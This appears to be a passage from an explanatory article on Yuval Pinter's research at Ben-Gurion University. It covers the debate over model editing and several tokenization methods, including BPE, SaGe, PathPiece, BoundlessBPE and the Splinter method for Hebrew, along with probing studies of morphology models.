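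Developers still offer attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and uses attention to pick out the sentences "most responsible" for its prediction. The system computes each sentence's vector separately, so each weight belongs to one sentence, which avoids the mixing problem. But other weights might still produce the same prediction.

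### The case against editing facts

Pinter and Michael Elhadad, a colleague at Ben-Gurion, later questioned another common assumption about what is inside a model. Model editing changes some of a language model's internal numbers to correct a particular fact, such as the name of the British prime minister. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023), Pinter and Elhadad argued against using it to keep models accurate, however good the editing methods become.

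Their first reason is that language models are not databases. They are trained to produce likely continuations of text, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, we should expect a model to repeat it. Editing the answer also doesn't help when the question rests on a false premise. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question, and replacing one agency with another would not improve its answer.

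The title refers to the problem of scale. Pinter and Elhadad counted more than 107 million entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each entry can hold many facts. Facts change faster than anyone could edit them one at a time, and choosing which ones to update introduces bias. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also infer that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Working out all such consequences is computationally very hard, even in systems built for logic, and an edit may also damage obscure facts that nobody thinks to check.

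They preferred systems that look facts up in an external source, which people can update and users can inspect. They admitted that a model may still ignore the retrieved text and repeat outdated information from its training. They made an exception for interpretability research, in which changing a model's internal numbers can help show how it works.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, replied that editing is still necessary because models in use have to learn new facts and people should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. They listed 12 unsolved problems with editing, which they treated as a research agenda rather than a reason to stop.

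The experiment by Hase and colleagues nevertheless supports much of Pinter and Elhadad's case. They trained a small language model on statements about an artificial world in which a person's school affected their likely occupation. They then edited single facts and compared the results with the correct probabilities, which they could calculate exactly. The model almost always learned the edited fact, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. They acknowledged that a larger model might do better.

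## Research on tokenization at Ben-Gurion University

Much of Pinter's research at Ben-Gurion concerns how to choose the word pieces that let a language model spell out any word. In *Beat them?* (2025), a talk at a tokenization workshop, Pinter distinguished between replacing tokenization, repairing it, and creating better vocabularies that fit into existing software. He wanted to see more of these vocabularies, since most developers don't want to change how they work.

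### Byte-pair encoding

Most of this work starts from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) brought word pieces into machine translation, where systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled rare words badly.

BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often. Suppose the training text contains *the* six times, *hat* four times, *hen* three times, *then* twice and *cat* once. The letters *h* and *e* are neighbours 11 times, more than any other pair, so *he* becomes the first new token. The program replaces the pair everywhere, turning *the* into *t-he*, and counts again:

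| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 8 | the |
| 3 | a + t | 5 | at |
| 4 | h + at | 4 | hat |

The vocabulary now has the six original letters and four longer tokens. To split a new word, the program applies the merges in the same order. *Chat* becomes *c-hat* and *heat* becomes *he-at*. These pieces are unrelated to the words' meanings because BPE only counts pairs.

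### Three separate choices

Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Is More Than Compression*, divide tokenization into three stages:

1. Pre-tokenization splits the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, and no token may cross from one chunk to the next. A space normally belongs to the word after it, so " New" can be a token but " New York" cannot.
2. Vocabulary construction chooses the tokens. BPE does this by merging. WordPiece also merges, but favours pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Unigram starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the tokens that contribute least to the probability of the training text.
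3. Segmentation, or inference, applies the finished vocabulary to new text. Depending on the method, *intractable* might become *in-tractable*, *int-ract-able* or *in-trac-table*.

The name BPE often refers to both building a vocabulary and using it to split text into tokens, but developers can combine a vocabulary from one method with inference from another. The merges in the table split the invented word *hathe* into *h-a-the*, because *the* forms early and includes the *t*. With the same vocabulary, greedy inference, which takes the longest available token from left to right, would produce *hat-he*.

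The lab collaborates most regularly on this research with Kensho Technologies, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Craig Schmidt, Varshini Reddy and Chris Tanner work. Omri Uzan, Bar Gazit and Gal Astrach of Ben-Gurion were each first author of a paper with Pinter, and their e-mail addresses suggest that they were students.

### Choosing tokens by context

Pinter and Shaked Yehezkel, who was at Tel Aviv University, designed SaGe, the lab's main contribution to vocabulary construction, to remove ambiguous tokens (*Incorporating Context into Subword Vocabularies*, 2023). In the paper's English example, BPE made *og* a token because it is frequent, then used it in *dial-og-ues*, *pseud-og-ene* and *St-o-og-es*. A model has to learn one embedding for *og* from these unrelated contexts.

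SaGe starts with a BPE vocabulary that is too large and trains an embedding for every token. It then measures how well each token predicts its neighbours:

L = −Σ log σ(t · c)

The sum covers every token in the text, with embedding t, and each of its near neighbours, with embedding c. The product t · c is larger when the two embeddings point in similar directions, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A neighbour with a value of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to L, while one with a value of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so L is low when tokens predict their neighbours well.

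The program tests a token by removing it, splitting the affected sentences again and recalculating L. It discards the tokens whose removal raises L least. Yehezkel and Pinter reduced the vocabulary from 20,000 tokens to 16,000 in batches of 100. This removed *og*, so *pseudogene* became *pseud-ogene* and *Stooges* became *St-o-o-g-e-s*. They considered the single letters an improvement because they signal to the model that the word is unknown, instead of suggesting that *og* has a meaning.

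They then trained BERT-type models with each vocabulary. These are the percentages of correct answers on four of the tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Task | BPE | SaGe |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (English) | 66.17 | 74.83 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (English) | 62.76 | 64.00 |
| Is this film review positive? (English) | 80.54 | 79.85 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Turkish) | 41.20 | 46.46 |

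SaGe also helped models find names, raising the F1 score from 0.714 to 0.750 in English and from 0.466 to 0.548 in Turkish. It did worse only on the film reviews. However, the models were weak. The Turkish task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Yehezkel and Pinter attributed the models' low English scores mostly to the small amount of training text and partly to the small vocabulary.

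SaGe took about ten times as long as BPE to build a vocabulary, and it encoded a sample of Wikipedia in 4.5 million tokens, compared with 4 million for BPE. Kensho Technologies later did most of the work on a second version, which Pinter describes as faster.

### Applying a vocabulary to new text

In *Greed is All You Need*, Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied inference separately from vocabulary construction. They applied seven inference methods to English vocabularies from BPE, WordPiece, Unigram and SaGe, at three sizes. Training a language model for every combination would have taken a lot of compute, so they scored the tokenizers directly.

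Some of their measures check whether the splits match the meaningful parts of words, as in *un-believ-able*. Others measure how efficiently the tokens encode text. A third group comes from 2023 work by Lisa Beinborn and Pinter that used experiments where people decide whether a string of letters is a word. On this view, a good tokenizer should split strings that people find difficult into more pieces.

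Greedy inference worked surprisingly well for the most common tokenizers, and SaGe's splits followed word structure most closely. According to Pinter, another inference method was always better than the default on at least one measure. Earlier researchers had found that Unigram's splits followed word structure better than BPE's, and he attributed that gap mainly to inference. If so, a developer could get much of Unigram's advantage without changing the vocabulary.

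The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2024, one of the field's main conferences. But its scores don't show that a language model would perform better. Pinter acknowledged this in the talk and asked when a higher score of this kind indicates better performance on real tasks.

### Are fewer tokens better?

In 2019 Matthias Gallé had argued that BPE works well because it compresses text into few tokens. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues built PathPiece, which splits a text into the smallest number of tokens that a given vocabulary allows. It moves through the text and records the fewest tokens needed to reach each position:

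n(e) = 1 + min n(s)

Here e is a position in the text, and s is the start of any token that ends there. Once the program reaches the end of the text, it follows the best choices backwards to recover the split. PathPiece also has its own method of building a vocabulary, which removes the tokens whose loss would least increase the total number of tokens.

The researchers compared 18 combinations of pre-tokenization, vocabulary and inference, each at three vocabulary sizes, so they trained 54 language models with 350 million parameters each. They trained another ten with up to 2.4 billion parameters. They evaluated each model on ten multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score 32%.

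The clearest evidence comes from changing only the inference method. These are the average scores of the smaller models:

| Vocabulary | Usual inference | Fewest possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 49.0 | 46.5 |
| Unigram | 49.0 | 43.6 |

Using fewer tokens made both worse. However, the highest average in the study, 49.4, came from a version of PathPiece that started from a large BPE vocabulary and also minimised the number of tokens. Its lead over BPE, Unigram and WordPiece was not statistically significant. The same method averaged 44.7 when it started from common strings of characters instead. The results are evidence against the idea that fewer tokens make a better model, but they don't show that compression is harmful.

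Pre-tokenization also affected the scores. The version of PathPiece that ignored word boundaries scored 43.2, the lowest of the 18. The best version of SaGe scored 48.6, slightly below ordinary BPE, so its earlier advantage did not carry over to these larger models and different tasks.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives a reason for caution when comparing PathPiece with Unigram: they differ in more than whether they aim for compression, because PathPiece also considers how longer tokens could replace the one it removes. This doesn't affect the table above, where the vocabulary stays the same.

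Another argument for compression is that a model needs less computation to process or write a text that is split into fewer tokens. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, even if compression does nothing for accuracy.

### Tokens that cross word boundaries

Pre-tokenization also limits how much a better tokenizer can achieve. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found that BPE and WordPiece turned well over 90% of the chunks in a large English sample into single tokens, most of them common words. Once " the" is a token, ordinary BPE cannot merge it any further, so different tokenizers treat most of the text identically.

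Their method, BoundlessBPE, lets two neighbouring chunks merge once each has become a single token. In *Tip of the hat*, the letters first combine as usual until " of" and " the" are complete. The program then counts " of" followed by " the" as a possible merge, in competition with all the ordinary ones. The pair is very common, so it soon becomes one token:

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| BPE | "Tip", " of", " the", " hat" |
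| BoundlessBPE | "Tip", " of the", " hat" |

The researchers call tokens that span more than one word superwords. With them, *To be or not to be* takes three tokens instead of six: "To be", " or not" and " to be". Some superwords, such as " of the", aren't meaningful phrases. Superwords are partly meant to make the most frequent tokens less frequent. For example, occurrences of " the" are now split between that token and many longer ones that contain it.

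BoundlessBPE also deletes a token if more than 90% of its occurrences were inside a new, longer token. For example, BPE may build *between* from *bet* and *ween*, after which *ween* is almost useless but still takes up a place in the vocabulary. Pinter had studied a similar problem with Marco Cognetta, Rico Sennrich and others in a 2024 paper on trimming BPE vocabularies, which appeared at a workshop on negative results.

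With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, 31.3% of merges crossed a word boundary. Across the vocabulary sizes tested, each token covered at least 19.7% more text than with the older methods. The tokens also occurred more evenly, which raised Rényi efficiency by at least 21%. Rényi efficiency is a weak guide to quality, because Cognetta and others showed in 2024 that a tokenizer can score higher on it while performing worse. The gain in compression is more useful because it reduces the number of steps a model needs to process a text.

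The original BoundlessBPE program was too slow for practical use, taking 4.7 days of processor time to train on one gigabyte of text. In *Faster Superword Tokenization*, Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) cut this to 603 seconds by splitting training into two phases, so that whole documents no longer had to be kept in memory. They also found that BoundlessBPE produced nearly the same result as SuperBPE, a similar method, but could automatically determine a setting that SuperBPE's users had to choose by hand.

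Schmidt, Krumdick and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization with Split Trees*, went back to splitting single words, this time from the top down. Their method considers every way to cut a word in two and chooses the cut whose rarer half is most common. For *Kentucky*, one option is *K* and *entucky*. *K* occurs 1.37 million times in their data, but *entucky* only 10,647 times. *Kent* and *ucky* occur 15,944 and 31,457 times, so the method cuts there. It then cuts each half in the same way until only single bytes remain. (A byte is a small unit of computer storage, enough for one unaccented letter.)

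The result is a tree for each word, which does not depend on any vocabulary. To split a word, the program starts at the top of the word's tree and follows each branch down to the first piece that is in the vocabulary. If *Kentucky* is missing but *Kent* and *ucky* are present, those become the tokens. Schmidt and colleagues then choose the vocabulary that minimises the total number of tokens. The group had questioned whether compression leads to better models but still pursues it, presumably because shorter sequences take less computation to process.

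Pinter has also worked on Unigram with Sander Land, his co-author on *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (2025).

### Hebrew roots and patterns

All these methods build tokens from neighbouring characters, which suits English better than Hebrew. Most Hebrew words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern that puts other letters before, after and between them. Some English words change in a similar way, such as *sing*, *sang* and *sung*.

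The Hebrew for "to work", *la'avod*, has five written letters, roughly L-ʿ-V-O-D, where ʿ stands for the letter ayin. The letters of its root, ʿ-V-D, are next to each other in *avadti*, "I worked", so BPE could make them a token, but in *la'avod* the O separates V from D. A BPE tokenizer with 2,000 tokens split *la'avod* into Lʿ and VOD, which divided the root and hid the word's connection with *avadti*.

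Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* by rearranging the letters before tokenization. Their program, Splinter, removes the pattern letters one at a time and records where each had been. From *la'avod* it removes the O at position 3 and the L at position 0, counting from zero. This leaves the root ʿVD intact, and the same BPE method then produces one token for the two removed letters and one for the root. The recorded positions make it possible to restore the original word.

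Splinter uses word counts to learn which letters to remove. For each word of four or more letters, it removes each letter in turn and checks how common the remaining string is as a word. For example, removing the O from *la'avod* leaves another valid form, but removing the D leaves a non-word. Hebrew has far fewer patterns than roots, so pattern letters recur in the same positions, and their removals get the highest total scores. When Splinter processes a new word, it chooses each removal by looking a few removals ahead.

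Each combination of a letter and a position needs its own symbol, so Hebrew needed 252 symbols. The team stored them as Chinese characters because they could not get the tokenizer software to accept private symbols.

Shaltiel and Avi Shmidman work at DICTA, an Israeli organisation whose DictaBERT model was the best available for the Hebrew tasks in the study. The team trained a new model on the same text and with the same settings, changing only the tokenization:

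| Task | DictaBERT | With Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, exact matches (%) | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Working out sentence structure (%) | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Separating prefixes from words (%) | 99.1 | 99.3 |

The improvement on question answering amounts to about 27 of the 1,500 test questions. One question asked when the first "excavations" took place, and its passage described one excavation in 1911 and another in 1923–1924. The passage referred to the 1911 excavation with the singular "his excavation", which differs from the plural in its middle and final letters. DictaBERT answered 1923, from a sentence containing the exact plural, while the Splinter model correctly answered 1911. Gazit and colleagues think the Splinter model recognised the shared root, which is plausible but hard to confirm from a single answer. For prefixes, the small rise in accuracy removes more than a fifth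 of the remaining errors.

Splinter splits text into slightly more tokens. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the average Hebrew word went from 1.146 tokens to 1.165. With only 800, which is closer to the share that Hebrew might get in a multilingual model, it went from 2.543 to 2.890. The method is also less suitable for Malay, which inserts affixes into words, because every removal has to leave a real word. For Arabic and Malay, the team examined the tokens but did not train language models.

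Other researchers have since found that tokenization matters for Hebrew verbs. In *Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms*, Samo and Merlo (2026) report that a multilingual model that processed text as single characters failed to capture the structure of these verbs, while a Hebrew model whose tokens matched the parts of words did very well. The models were also trained on different languages, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap.

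### Looking for sounds inside a model

Pinter has also continued the kind of interpretability work he began with *Character Eyes*. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) asked whether models that learn to inflect words also learn the properties of the sounds involved. They trained small transformers in seven languages to turn basic forms into inflected ones, such as *hug* into *hugged*. The models received phonetic symbols instead of ordinary spelling, with no information about how the sounds were related.

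The properties matter because grammar often depends on them. The Turkish word *kebap* becomes *kebabı* when it is a definite object. The final *p* changes to *b*, which differs mainly in being voiced (the vocal cords vibrate). Turkish also has vowel harmony, under which the vowels in a word generally share properties such as whether the speaker rounds the lips.

To look for a property, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that tries to predict it from the model's internal numbers. A powerful probe might simply memorise the answers, so they measured how many bits it needed to encode them as it learned:

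C = n log₂ 3 / L

Each of the n labels has one of three values (present, absent or irrelevant), and L is the number of bits the probe needs. For 100 labels, guessing evenly among the three values takes about 158 bits. A probe that needed 79 would score 2, and one that did no better than guessing would score 1. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, every score was below 1.

Properties that depend on nearby sounds were already clear in the embeddings of single sounds. Voicing scored relatively well in Turkish, and the inflection models' highest score was for length in Hungarian, where nearly every sound has a long and a short version. Vowel harmony was much clearer in the transformer's later vectors, which combine information from the whole word. This makes sense, because one vowel alone can't show whether it matches the others.

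Models trained only to copy words did as well as the inflection models on single sounds, and sometimes better. Astrach and Pinter suspected noise in the data, but the result also suggests that a model can learn much about sounds without learning grammar. This fits the common practice of training models to copy before training them to inflect. As in the dispute over attention, finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. The probes did not test whether removing a property would change the inflected form.
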